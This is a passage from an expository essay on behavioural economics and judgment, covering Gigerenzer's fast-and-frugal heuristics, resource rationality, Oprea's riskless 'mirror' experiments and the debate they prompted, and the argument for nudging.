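Here is the comparison of Hamburg and Cologne.

| Clue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 100% | No | No |
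| Once an exposition site | 91% | Yes | Yes |
| Team in the top league | 87% | Yes | Yes |
| On the Intercity rail line | 78% | Yes | Yes |
| State capital | 77% | Yes | No |
| One-letter licence plate | 75% | No | Yes |
| University | 71% | Yes | Yes |

The first four clues don't separate Hamburg from Cologne. The fifth favours Hamburg, so a person using take-the-best correctly answers Hamburg and never considers the licence plates, which favour Cologne. Someone who counted features would find five for each city and have to guess. But take-the-best gives the wrong answer for Essen and Dortmund. Both were exposition sites and only Dortmund had a team, so the rule picks Dortmund, but Essen was larger.

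Gigerenzer and Goldstein also tried a cruder heuristic, Minimalist, which checks the clues in random order. It can produce circular judgments. Suppose city A has only a football team, city B only a university and city C only a state parliament. A person who happens to check football first when comparing A with B, universities first when comparing B with C, and parliaments first when comparing C with A could judge A larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A. Gigerenzer and Goldstein accept this, but argue that a rule that can break transitivity need not do so often, or lose much accuracy when it does.

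### When recognising fewer names helps

The first step of take-the-best is a heuristic in its own right, the recognition heuristic. If a person recognises only one of two things, she should infer that it scores higher on whatever is being compared. This makes sense for comparing the sizes of cities because people hear more about large ones.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer, in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, worked out how accurate a person who uses it will be. Suppose she recognises *n* of *N* items and answers questions about every possible pair. Let *α* be the recognition validity, the share of pairs with one familiar item in which the familiar one really is larger. Let *β* be the knowledge validity, her chance of being right when she recognises both. Her expected share of correct answers is

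$$f(n)=2\cdot\frac{n}{N}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}\,\alpha+\frac{N-n}{N}\cdot\frac{N-n-1}{N-1}\cdot\frac12+\frac{n}{N}\cdot\frac{n-1}{N-1}\,\beta$$

The three terms cover pairs in which she recognises one item, neither and both. In their example, three sisters take a test on the 100 largest German cities, with *α* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.6. The middle sister recognises 50 cities. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, she recognises one city in 2,500, neither in 1,225 and both in 1,225, so her score is

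$$0.505\times0.8+0.247\times0.5+0.247\times0.6\approx0.68$$

The eldest recognises all 100 cities, so she can never use the recognition heuristic, and she scores 60 per cent. The youngest recognises none and scores 50 per cent.

Recognising only some of the items gives more accurate answers than recognising all of them if *α* is greater than *β* and both stay constant as a person learns more names. But people who learn a city's name usually learn other things about it. When Goldstein and Gigerenzer simulated a learner who also knew nine facts about each city, the advantage of recognising fewer cities nearly disappeared.

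The evidence from real people is limited. Students in Chicago scored about the same on German cities (71.4 per cent) as on American ones (71.1 per cent), which is surprising given how much more they knew about their own country. Sixteen people in Munich answered questions about American cities in four weekly sessions, and their accuracy on repeated questions fell from 74.8 to 71.3 per cent as unfamiliar names became familiar. The drop was in the predicted direction, but it was small and came from a very small group.

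### Why ignoring information can help

Statisticians divide the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

$$\text{total error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}+\text{noise}$$

Bias is the gap between a method's average prediction and the true average. Variance is how much its predictions change from one data set to another. Noise here means unpredictable variation in the outcome itself, which no method can remove.

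Suppose a man's new drive to work takes 25 minutes on half of all days and 35 on the rest, at random, but he doesn't know this. To predict tomorrow's drive, he could use today's time, the average of the last three days, or a website's fixed estimate of 33 minutes.

| Method | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's time | 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Average of three days | 0 | 8.3 | 25 | 33.3 |
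| Always 33 minutes | 9 | 0 | 25 | 34 |

The website always gets the average wrong, but it is more accurate than an unbiased method that uses only one day of data. After three days, the man's own data give a slightly better estimate. A biased method therefore helps most when data are scarce.

Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same thing with temperatures. They fitted curves to 30 noisy readings from an artificial yearly pattern. A curve too simple to match the true pattern predicted new temperatures better than a very flexible one that could match it, because the flexible curve also fitted the noise in the 30 readings.

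Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, estimates a weight for each clue while allowing for overlap between clues, and those estimates change from sample to sample. Take-the-best needs only the order of the clues, and Gigerenzer and Brighton traced its advantage almost entirely to lower variance. But in one of their artificial environments, where the clues were unrelated to one another, it did worse than a version that took overlap into account.

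### Contests with statistical methods

In their first contest, Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who knew varying amounts about the 83 German cities. Take-the-best got 65.8 per cent of comparisons right on average, compared with 65.7 per cent for regression, and used about 6 of the 20 available pieces of information per pair. But the clue order and the regression weights both came from the cities in the quiz, so this wasn't really a test of prediction.

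Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran a better test in 1999 with 20 real data sets on subjects such as house prices, school drop-out rates and homelessness. They fitted each method to half the cases and tested it on the other half. Take-the-best was right 71 per cent of the time, counting features 69, regression 68 and Minimalist 65. Take-the-best checked 2.4 clues on average, against 7.7 for regression.

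Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008) report in *One-Reason Decision Making* that a more sophisticated method, a Bayesian network, beat take-the-best by up to three points on the same 20 problems. The network estimates how the clues depend on one another, which took days of computing. The researchers had also turned numerical clues about homelessness, such as the unemployment rate, into yes-or-no ones, which discarded information that regression might have used. The contests are good evidence that relying on one clue often works nearly as well as using more, but weak evidence that it generally works better.

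In standard investment theory, a saver should choose the mix of assets that best balances average return against risk. With 25 assets, the saver must estimate 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 figures for how pairs of assets move together. In 2009, the economists Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 such methods with putting an equal amount into each asset, using seven sets of market data. None was consistently better than the equal split. They calculated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat it with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

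The result of splitting money equally depends on which funds a pension plan offers. A saver who splits hers equally across nine share funds and one bond fund would put 90 per cent of it into shares.

Choosing shares by name recognition has much weaker support. Goldstein and Gigerenzer cite a 1999 study in which portfolios of well-known companies matched or beat the market on average. According to Collins's review of *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, the researchers warned that this was a single experiment in a rising market, and American shares that Americans recognised did worse than the market.

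Managers at three companies used a simple rule to decide whether a customer had gone for good: they checked whether the person had bought anything in the last nine months (six at one company). Marewski and colleagues report that this rule was right for 83, 77 and 77 per cent of customers, while a standard statistical model was right for 75, 77 and 74 per cent.

### Do people use these rules?

People may not use a rule even if it is accurate. When 22 Chicago students judged which of two German cities was larger, they chose a familiar city over an unfamiliar one 90 per cent of the time. But they might have known that the city was large, not merely heard of it. Goldstein and Gigerenzer therefore taught 21 other students that cities with top football teams tend to be larger, and told them that certain familiar cities had none. Given this information, an unfamiliar city, which might have a team,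 was the better choice. The students still chose the familiar city in 273 of 296 cases.

The psychologists Benjamin Hilbig and Tobias Richter doubted that most people rely on such heuristics. In *Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011), they argue that Gigerenzer and Brighton's case that they do, including a reanalysis of data on the recognition heuristic, is conceptually and methodologically flawed.

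The evidence suggests that some people use take-the-best some of the time. Jörg Rieskamp and Hoffrage had people pick the most profitable of four companies. A version of take-the-best best fitted their choices when they had 20 seconds to decide, but a method that combined several clues fitted better when they had 50 seconds.

A person with several rules needs a way to choose between them. In another experiment, participants acted as bank consultants and judged which of two firms was more creditworthy. At first, about 30 per cent of their choices matched take-the-best. Once they received feedback, the share rose in a group where take-the-best was usually right and fell in a group where weighing all the clues was usually right. People can therefore learn which rule to use when feedback is quick and reliable, but someone choosing a pension may wait decades for feedback.

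People who use these rules also have to learn which clues are most reliable. In the 20 contests, checking clues in random order instead of by validity lowered accuracy by six percentage points, which took the simple rule from slightly more accurate than regression to slightly less accurate.

### Environments that sellers design

Recognition is a good clue to a city's size only because news coverage links the two. Goldstein and Gigerenzer counted how often the *Chicago Tribune* mentioned each large German city. The number of articles correlated 0.70 with population and 0.79 with the number of Chicago residents who recognised the city. Recognition was more closely correlated with newspaper coverage than with population.

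Anyone who can buy publicity can exploit people's reliance on recognition. Goldstein and Gigerenzer describe advertisements for the clothing company Benetton that showed a dying AIDS patient and a corpse in a pool of blood but said nothing about clothes. The photographer, Oliviero Toscani, reported that the advertisements put the brand among the five best known in the world. In the Munich experiment, when participants in the last session judged which of two cities was larger, they chose names they had seen only in the laboratory over new ones 74 per cent of the time, although seeing a name in an experiment is no evidence of a city's size.

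Gigerenzer and his supporters can reply that the theory predicts this, because the heuristic should fail where recognition has little to do with quality. But a shopper can't easily tell whether she knows a brand because it is good or because it is advertised, so evidence that the heuristic works on German cities gives her little help in deciding whether to rely on it.

### The charge of a "bias bias"

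Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, accused behavioural economists of a bias towards seeing systematic errors where there are only random ones or none at all. He attributed this bias to three mistakes by researchers and to the narrow norms he had criticised in the 1990s.

Researchers who call an intuition biased may overlook how small samples behave. People think the coin sequence H-H-T is more likely than H-H-H, although the two are equally likely in three tosses. In four tosses, however, H-H-T appears somewhere in 4 of the 16 possible sequences and H-H-H in only 3. In 20 tosses, H-H-H-T appears about 75 per cent of the time and H-H-H-H about 50 per cent. The intuition may therefore come from accurate experience. Gigerenzer accepts that it is still wrong about exactly three tosses, and he doesn't defend the gambler's fallacy.

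Researchers can also mistake noise for bias. In the 1978 study of causes of death, people seemed to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. Random errors alone would produce this pattern through regression to the mean. When Hertwig and colleagues repeated the study but started from people's estimates rather than the actual frequencies, the pattern reversed. The causes that people thought were rare were more common than they had guessed. The same reversal occurs with confidence. People who say they are 100 per cent sure may be right 90 per cent of the time, but on questions that everyone gets right, average confidence may also be only 90 per cent.

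This is a strong objection to those two findings, but it can't explain the largest effects. Even if people answered a two-option question entirely at random, only half would be wrong, and far more than half were wrong in Tversky and Kahneman's two-option version of the Linda problem.

The last is to treat logically equivalent descriptions as if they gave people the same information. Gigerenzer overstates the evidence when he says that the framing effect in the disease problem vanished in study after study once the sure option stated both how many people would be saved and how many would not. DeKay later found the effect in many pairs of descriptions with matching information.

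Gigerenzer also denies that biases are known to be stubborn or costly. He cites a two-hour course in natural frequencies that raised the share of Bayesian problems students solved correctly from 10 to 90 per cent, with no decline three months later. On costs, he cites a 2016 review by Hal Arkes and colleagues. In more than 100 studies of intransitive preferences, they found no case of a trader turning someone into a money pump, and in over 1,000 studies of preference reversals, trading or financial feedback largely removed the reversals and their costs.

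Kahneman and Tversky answered an earlier version of the critique in 1996 by pointing out that judgments of frequency can also be badly biased. Gigerenzer replied that he had never said otherwise, and that his models predict when such judgments will be wrong. Defenders have better evidence on costs, which comes from outside the laboratory. The gym members on the wrong contract lost money, and the investors who sold their winning shares and kept the losers earned less than they could have. These losses don't come from breaking transitivity, so they are compatible with Arkes's review, but they count against Gigerenzer's broader claim that there is little evidence that biases cost people money.

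## Resource rationality: errors as the price of limited thinking

Gym members and investors lose money through their errors, but avoiding an error has a price too, because thinking takes time and effort. Resource rationality is the view that people should use, and to a large extent do use, the way of thinking that gains them the most after they subtract that price. The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths gave it its standard form, which *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) sets out. The resource rationality of a heuristic *h* is

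$$RR(h)=E[\text{utility of the result}]-E[\text{cost of the time and mental effort}]$$

where *E* means the average to expect. The best heuristic is the one with the highest score among those that a person's brain can carry out.

Suppose a woman needs a phone contract. If she takes the first one she sees, she saves nothing and spends no effort. Comparing three contracts saves her $40 on average and takes effort she would pay $10 to avoid. Comparing all sixty saves $55 and takes effort she would pay $90 to avoid. Subtracting the value of the effort from the savings gives $0, $30 and −$35, so she should compare three contracts, although she will then usually miss the cheapest one.

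In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), Griffiths uses this idea to explain why people disappoint psychologists but impress computer scientists. Limited computing power forces people to take shortcuts that lead to errors, but it also forces them to use that power well, which is why they can solve so many kinds of problem.

Gigerenzer tested shortcuts against statistical methods and found that ignoring information can make an answer more accurate even when thinking takes no effort, whereas Lieder and Griffiths mostly explain why people accept a less accurate answer to save effort. Lieder and Griffiths also keep the idea of finding the best option, which Gigerenzer and Simon gave up. Simon's house seller takes the first offer of $15,000 without asking whether $15,000 is the right figure to wait for. A resource-rational seller would need the figure that best balances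 a higher price against the trouble of waiting and calculating.

### Stopping when another step costs too much

Tversky and Kahneman thought anchoring happens because people adjust their estimates too little. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues argued in 2018 that people may stop adjusting at the right moment. In their model, a person starts from the anchor and tries small random changes to the estimate, tending to keep those that make it more plausible. Each step takes the same time and removes roughly the same share of the remaining error, so early steps help a lot and later ones help little.

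Suppose a man's first estimate, his anchor, is 64 units too high, and each step of adjustment halves the error. Each unit of error left at the end will cost him 1 cent, and each step takes effort worth 5 cents. The first three steps save him 32, 16 and 8 cents. A fourth would save only 4, so he stops while his estimate is still 8 units too high. Someone who starts 64 units too low stops 8 units too low. People with the same anchor would therefore all err in the same direction, even though each had made the best tradeoff between error and effort. If each unit of error cost 4 cents, they would take five steps and end up 2 units off.

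Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested this with an estimation task in which they controlled the cost of time and the cost of errors. People adjusted further when errors cost more and less far when time cost more, whether the researchers supplied the anchor or people came up with it themselves. The model fits ordinary anchoring questions less well, since paying people for accuracy did not weaken anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment or among the students in Nairobi. Perhaps people who don't know which way to adjust gain little from adjusting further. If so, their estimates stay near the anchor because of ignorance rather than the time and effort of thinking.

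### Blurred numbers and uncertain answers

In *Implications of Rational Inattention* (2003), the economist Christopher Sims applied similar reasoning to information. He assumed that people can take in only a limited amount, measured the way engineers measure the capacity of a communication line, so they have to choose what to follow and how closely. A shopkeeper may know her rent and wages exactly but have only a vague idea of national inflation. When prices rise everywhere, she notices late and only in part, so she raises her own prices too slowly. Her error has a predictable direction, even though she may have divided her attention as well as anyone could.

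People can also have an imprecise impression of a number after seeing it. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2021), Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford proposed that people perceive sums of money much as they perceive brightness or loudness, with larger errors for larger quantities. When an impression is imprecise, it is sensible to shift the estimate towards a typical value.

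In a simplified version, the sums in an experiment are usually about $15, and a woman perceives any sum as 80 per cent of its true value plus 20 per cent of $15. A sure $14 looks like $14.20 to her, and $30 looks like $27. An even chance of $30 therefore seems worth $13.50, so she takes the sure $14, although the gamble pays $15 on average. She appears to dislike risk only because she misperceives the amounts. This is another possible answer to Rabin's puzzle about small gambles, since it doesn't assume that extra money matters less to her as she gets richer.

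Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber applied a similar idea to probabilities in their 2023 paper on cognitive uncertainty, a person's uncertainty about which decision is best for them, given their own tastes. In their account, people who are unsure how to value something lean towards a default answer, such as 50–50. Enke and Graeber (2026) give an example of their own uncertainty in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, where they write that they couldn't say exactly what sure sum they would accept in place of a 75 per cent chance of $80.

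If a man gives the stated probability a weight of 0.6 and a default of 50 per cent a weight of 0.4, he treats a 10 per cent chance as

$$0.6\times10+0.4\times50=26\text{ per cent}$$

and a 90 per cent chance as 74 per cent. This reproduces all four of prospect theory's attitudes to risk.

| Gamble | Average result | Seems worth | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance to win $100 | +$10 | +$26 | Risk-seeking |
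| 90% chance to win $100 | +$90 | +$74 | Cautious |
| 10% chance to lose $100 | −$10 | −$26 | Cautious |
| 90% chance to lose $100 | −$90 | −$74 | Risk-seeking |

The same blend can also produce conservatism. In Edwards's kind of problem, the correct answer after twelve red balls and eight white is 94 per cent, but the blend gives 76 per cent. A more confident person who gave the stated figure a weight of 0.9 would treat 10 per cent as 14 per cent. In line with this, Enke and Graeber found stronger distortions among people who reported more uncertainty.

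But the weights must differ between questions. These weights would make a 1 per cent chance count as 21 per cent, compared with 6 per cent under prospect theory's formula. They would also lead people to pay for a ticket that could not win.

### Gambles with the risk taken out

If people misjudge gambles because it is hard to work out what a gamble is worth, they should make the same errors with riskless things that are equally hard to value. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this with sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 held nothing. Participants chose between the set and sure amounts that rose in $1 steps, which showed what they thought the set was worth.

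In the lottery version, a participant would receive the contents of one box, opened at random. In the version Oprea called a mirror, the participant would receive the contents of all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. Someone who dislikes risk can sensibly value the lottery at $18, but not the mirror, because its payoff is certain.

In an online experiment, Oprea gave 184 people 12 kinds of lottery and their mirrors, in random order. In both, people overvalued unlikely gains and undervalued likely ones, and did the opposite for losses. These four patterns were on average 97 per cent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80 per cent as strong. In one mirror, half the boxes took away $10 and the other half added a larger amount, so accepting was sure to pay a gain. People still tended to refuse unless the winning boxes added much more than $10.

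People who made bigger errors with mirrors also departed further from the average value in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.68. Oprea thinks the same mental shortcuts account for much of both. He suspects that many people never set the problem up properly, because a rough guess takes much less effort. He doesn't attribute the errors to difficult arithmetic, since using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference.

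Students given five times the stakes made smaller errors in both versions, as resource rationality predicts. But Oprea changed the participants and the stakes together, so the result doesn't show which mattered. The students' choices in the mirrors also resembled their choices in the lotteries less closely. In the mirrors, the four attitudes were 82 per cent as strong as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 54 per cent as strong.

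### Did people understand the mirrors?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data in 2025, and Simonsohn described the results on Data Colada. Before the experiment, participants had answered questions about how the boxes paid, and 75 per cent got at least one wrong. Among those who answered them all correctly, the median valuation of the mirrors was correct, while the median valuation of the lotteries followed prospect theory. Confusion seems to have been common, as about 21 per cent of Oprea's participants valued a plainly worse prospect above a better one, such as 10 boxes of $25 above 90 boxes of $25, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier experiments.

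Some people probably mistook the mirrors for lotteries. Others may have answered carelessly, and careless answers can resemble the pattern prospect theory predicts. Someone who picks amounts between $0 and $25 at random will average about $12.50, which is far too much for 10 boxes of $25, worth $2.50, and far too little for 90 boxes, worth $22.50.

Asking people to choose between two options avoids this problem, because random choices split evenly instead of imitating prospect theory. In one such experiment, Wu found that people treated lotteries and mirrors very differently, but Oprea cites an earlier one by Ferdinand Vieider in which people's choices for the two were nearly identical.

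Oprea (2025) replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the reanalysis depends on using the median. Among people who got every question right, the average valuation of the mirrors was still wrong in the direction of prospect theory, and their errors still predicted how they valued lotteries. Both sides can be right. If five people value a $2.50 mirror at $2.50, $2.50, $2.50, $6 and $12, the median is correct but the average is $5.10. Oprea added that the questions were meant to teach. Participants had to correct each mistake before moving on, and the error rate for mirrors fell by more than half as they went through the questions.

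However, the average valuation is a poor guide to the kind of error people make. Someone valuing that mirror can be at most $2.50 too low but as much as $22.50 too high, so even haphazard errors will push the average up. In his *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea largely accepts this. He says he designed the mirrors to detect such careless behaviour because it also distorts what people say about lotteries. That is a reasonable point about surveys that ask for valuations, but a much weaker explanation of the original prospect theory experiments, which mostly offered a choice between two options.

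Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, disputes Oprea's conclusion but not his data. He points out that Kahneman and Tversky never thought prospect theory described rational choices. They wrote in 1979 that its departures from expected utility had "normatively unacceptable consequences", and they based the shape of its curves partly on how people perceive brightness and temperature, which does not involve risk. Wakker therefore argues that finding the same curves in Oprea's riskless mirrors supports the theory.

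Part of the disagreement is over the word "preference", which Oprea uses for what is really best for a person and most economists use for whatever the person chooses. Oprea says he was supporting one of two old interpretations of prospect theory, that it describes people's shortcuts rather than their tastes.

### Which choices could be improved?

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors in riskless tasks are good evidence of errors in risky ones. They call a choice improvable if a planner who had the person's information and goals, but could calculate perfectly, would choose differently. They avoid the word "mistake" because a shortcut can be improvable and still be worth taking for the effort it saves.

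In one type of task, they had people choose, for example, between a sure $14 and a 50 per cent chance of $30. In the riskless version, the second option paid 50 per cent of $30. The sure amount was $1 below the average value of the other option in half the tasks and $1 above it in the rest, so someone who didn't mind risk would have taken it half the time. People took it in 76 per cent of the risky tasks and 64 per cent of the riskless ones. By Oprea's reasoning, the similar rates suggest that caution about small gambles is largely an error.

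The resemblance faded when the researchers made the riskless tasks clearer. In a new experiment with 300 people, a red box reminded participants when a task involved no risk, and they chose the sure amount in 56 per cent of riskless tasks and 77 per cent of risky ones. In another condition, people wrote down what each option would pay before they chose. Most of the apparent caution in riskless tasks came from people who thought they were gambling. When people had described a riskless task as risky, they took the sure amount 71 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent otherwise.

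These results also bear on Oprea's defence of his quiz. If quiz errors only picked out lazy participants who take shortcuts everywhere, those participants should also have followed prospect theory more closely in the real gambles. Bernheim and colleagues found that these participants were slightly less cautious, although Oprea's own data suggest the opposite. The new experiments are the best evidence so far that a taste for safety is real, or at least that mirrors can't explain it away. The experiments included no losses, so they don't show how much of loss aversion comes from complexity.

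Bernheim and colleagues also doubted that a lack of confidence reveals bad decisions. Their participants were less confident after choosing the gamble, and for half of the risky choices, the top reason was that people couldn't be sure what they would receive. That sounds like uncertainty about the gamble's outcome rather than about the decision.

Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people and asked those who gave this reason what they meant. Of those who rated it most important, 74 per cent said not knowing the outcome made them unsure which option they preferred. Enke and Graeber nevertheless agree that the measure can't identify mistakes by itself, because people are often right when unsure and wrong when confident. They suggest that many anomalies come from people's imperfect information about themselves. Someone who gives a middling answer because she doesn't know how much she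 minds risk may have neither unusual tastes nor a faulty way of choosing.

### Could any behaviour count as optimal?

Critics can object that resource rationality excuses any error. If a man ignores a base rate, a defender can say that considering it would have taken too much effort. If he had a fortune at stake, the defender can claim that the effort was greater still. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) argues in partial reply that researchers who use the approach must state which resources are limited. They then have to measure the cost of using those resources in one setting and use it to predict behaviour in another, or set the cost themselves, as Lieder and Griffiths's team did.

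The Nairobi results fit the view poorly by this test. The larger bonus made students willing to spend longer on the base-rate problem expressed in percentages, but they did no better. A defender can reply, probably correctly, that the students could not use the right method, but then they erred because they lacked the method, and the effort of thinking explains very little.

Some recent theories tie the cost down more tightly. Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, value a gamble as

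$$V=\text{expected utility}-c$$

where *c* depends on the gamble's probabilities and never on its prizes. When two gambles have the same probabilities, the cost cancels out and people should simply choose the one with the higher expected utility, a prediction that experiments could refute. The cost can also change suddenly. If an organiser splits a 50 per cent chance of $100 into a 25 per cent chance of $100 and a 25 per cent chance of $99.99, the average hardly moves, but the gamble now has an extra branch and may seem noticeably worse. Such a cost lowers the value of long shots too, so it can't by itself explain why people overpay for them, as leaning towards 50–50 can.

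*A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) also adjusts expected utility for complexity, but allows the weight on complexity to be negative for people who enjoy it. This makes the theory easier to fit to any one set of choices, so a better test is whether a weight estimated from some choices predicts others.

Another objection is that working out how to think also takes thought. To know that comparing three phone contracts is best, the woman would already need to know roughly how much each comparison would save her. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) treats finding the best strategy as a planning problem in which each computation is a move that carries a penalty. If she had to solve that problem as well, she would first have to decide how long to spend on it, and so on without end.

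The natural reply is that people don't calculate any of this, but rely on good habits they have acquired through evolution, teaching and experience. Friedman said much the same about his billiard player. This reply stops the regress but gives no reason to expect good habits where people have had little practice, as with a first mortgage. It also fits poorly with *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies*, which aims to find strategies that would help people choose better than they do now.

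### Mistakes, tastes and welfare

Suppose a man pays $26 to insure against a 10 per cent chance of losing $100. The purchase alone doesn't show whether he has made a mistake. If he has treated 10 per cent as 26 per cent and doesn't mind risk, he is overpaying by $16 on average, and an adviser could help him by explaining this. But if he understands the odds and would gladly pay $26 to stop worrying, talking him out of the policy would make him worse off.

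Oprea concludes that economists should ignore probability weighting and loss aversion when judging what is good for people. Wakker would use prospect theory to estimate these distortions in people's choices and correct for them, to find out what people really want. Bernheim and colleagues think the current tests are too unreliable for this. They would rather miss some errors than wrongly label a real preference an error, because that label can be used to justify overruling someone's free choice.

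Resource rationality adds the possibility that the man misjudged the odds because working them out properly would have been more than $16 worth of trouble. In that case, he was right to guess. But an actuary could do the calculation once for a million homeowners, at almost no cost to each, so they could still gain from help even if they had all been right to guess.

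## From bias to policy: the argument for nudging

A government that wants homeowners to buy the insurance an actuary has judged right for them could make it compulsory, tax people who go without it, or send everyone a leaflet. It could also have banks include the insurance in every new mortgage unless the buyer ticks a box to refuse. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised this last approach in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any option or changing incentives much. The tick box is a nudge because it makes the insurance the default, the option a buyer gets by doing nothing.

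Thaler and Sunstein (2003) had set out the principle five years earlier, in *Libertarian Paternalism*. They called a policy paternalistic if its designer chose it to steer people towards choices that will make them better off, and libertarian if it coerces nobody. They admitted that most economists would think the combination a contradiction, and they titled a longer version for lawyers *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*.

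In the same year, *Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2003) proposed a related test called asymmetric paternalism. A rule passes if it greatly helps people who make mistakes and costs other people little. Suppose 5 of every 100 people who buy from door-to-door sellers soon regret it, and each would save $200 by cancelling. A law that gives everyone three days to cancel saves those five people $1,000 in total. If it costs the other 95 buyers $2 each in delayed deliveries, their total cost is $190.

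Such policies try to prevent what economists call an internality, which is harm that people do to their later selves without taking full account of it. A woman with a β of 0.7, for example, gives future harm 70 per cent of its proper weight. If a bag of crisps will do her $1 of harm, she counts only 70 cents of it when she decides whether to buy the bag, and the other 30 cents is the internality. A tax of 30 cents would make her choose as if she had counted the full dollar, which is the reasoning behind "sin taxes" on fatty food or cigarettes.

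### Nudges and their neighbours

A tax is not a nudge, because it changes the price. The table shows how five policies might affect a smoker.

| Policy | Example | Effect on the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Shops may not sell cigarettes | She loses the option |
| Tax | Each packet costs $2 more | She pays more |
| Information | A leaflet gives the risk of lung cancer | She may learn something |
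| Nudge | Shops keep cigarettes out of sight | She is less likely to buy on impulse |
| Boost | A course teaches her to plan for cravings | She gains a skill |

The term "boost" comes from Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff. The two-hour course that taught students to turn percentages into counts was a boost. Students had to cooperate for it to work, and they could still use the skill after the course ended. A default, by contrast, works on people who pay no attention, and it stops working when someone changes it.

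Sunstein defines nudges more broadly, to include reminders and warnings. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that such a broad definition would also include slipping Valium into a rich uncle's dinner before asking him for a loan, or offering voters a course in decision theory. Hausman would keep the word for changes to the setting of a choice that make the prudent option easier to take. This definition seems more useful, since it picks out methods that can change people's behaviour even when they have learned nothing.

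Graphic warnings on cigarette packets fit several of these categories. A photograph of a diseased lung conveys a true fact, but it also upsets smokers who already know it. In *Paternalism and Psychology*, Glaeser (2006) reports George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue's argument that creating an impression of danger is much like a tax. If a picture reduces a smoker's enjoyment of each packet by $1, she is as badly off as if she had paid a $1 tax, but the government raises no revenue. The picture still counts as a nudge under Thaler and Sunstein's definition, because the only incentives in their definition are economic.

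Distance can also make it hard to say what counts as a nudge. Thaler and Sunstein suggest that a cafeteria could put its desserts in a separate place, so that diners have to get up again to fetch one. They think this is acceptable if the desserts are easy to find. Moving the desserts to another building would discourage more diners but would no longer be a nudge, and no exact distance separates the two cases.

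### The argument in steps

The case for nudging runs roughly as follows:

1. People make mistakes by their own standards.
2. The mistakes cost them something that matters.
3. Someone has to decide how to present the options, and the presentation affects what people choose.
4. That person can tell what people would choose if they were well informed and thinking clearly.
5. A change in presentation leaves people free to choose something else.
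6. So whoever presents the options should steer people towards what they would choose on reflection.

Thaler and Sunstein's best evidence for the opening steps of their argument comes from a study of pension savers by Shlomo Benartzi and Thaler. Employees brought in statements of their investments. The researchers showed them the range of retirement incomes they could expect from three unlabelled portfolios: their own, and the average and the median of their colleagues' choices. Only 20 per cent preferred their own portfolio to the median one. The employees judged the portfolios themselves, so the researchers did not impose a standard on them.

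Thaler and Sunstein also point out that 61 per cent of Americans were overweight or obese, and conclude that Americans could hardly be eating the best diet for them. This is weaker evidence, because some people know the health risks of what they eat and still prefer to eat it.

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70 per cent said they did. In a reply under the same title, the economist Robert Sugden (2017) objected that the question covered every part of life and every problem "large or small", and that it nudged people by first telling them that many others believed they had such an issue. He would rather count the people who accept an offer to restrain themselves. For example, a British betting firm with 2.7 million online customers had a "panic button" that temporarily locked a gambler's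 account, and customers used it about 3,000 times a week.

That is roughly one customer in 900 each week, or nearly 6 per cent over a year if a different person pressed the button each time. The yearly share would be far lower if the same people kept pressing it. Serious, admitted self-control problems therefore seem much rarer than Sunstein's 70 per cent, though some gamblers with a problem will not press the button.

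### Someone has to arrange the food

Suppose the director of a cafeteria discovers that diners take more of whatever comes first. She can arrange the food as she thinks best for them, arrange it at random, or try to make them as fat as possible. Thaler and Sunstein ask who would recommend either of the last two options. She can't avoid the choice by refusing to interfere, because the food has to go in some order.

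An employer with a pension plan is in the same position. It does not have to make "not enrolled" the default for new staff. It could require everyone to answer yes or no, but Thaler and Sunstein reply that this is also a way of arranging the choice, and that it overrules employees who would rather not decide.

Thaler and Sunstein are right that influence is often unavoidable, but they also claim that paternalism is unavoidable. By their own definition, a policy is paternalistic only if its designer *aims* to make people better off. A cafeteria director who arranges the food by price, or by what is quickest to serve, influences the diners without that aim. An essay in Cato Unbound uses the psychology of framing against Thaler and Sunstein. People tend to accept a question as it is posed, and "which kind of paternalism?" hides the option of choosing none.

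The argument also applies only to choices that need a starting point. A government does not have to print photographs on cigarette packets or send people text messages, so it needs another reason to do so.

### What people really want

Thaler and Sunstein say they want to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". But nudges work only on people whose choices depend on how the options are presented, and those people's judgment of what makes them better off may also depend on the presentation. Thaler and Sunstein respond by asking what a person would choose with complete information, unlimited mental ability and no lack of willpower.

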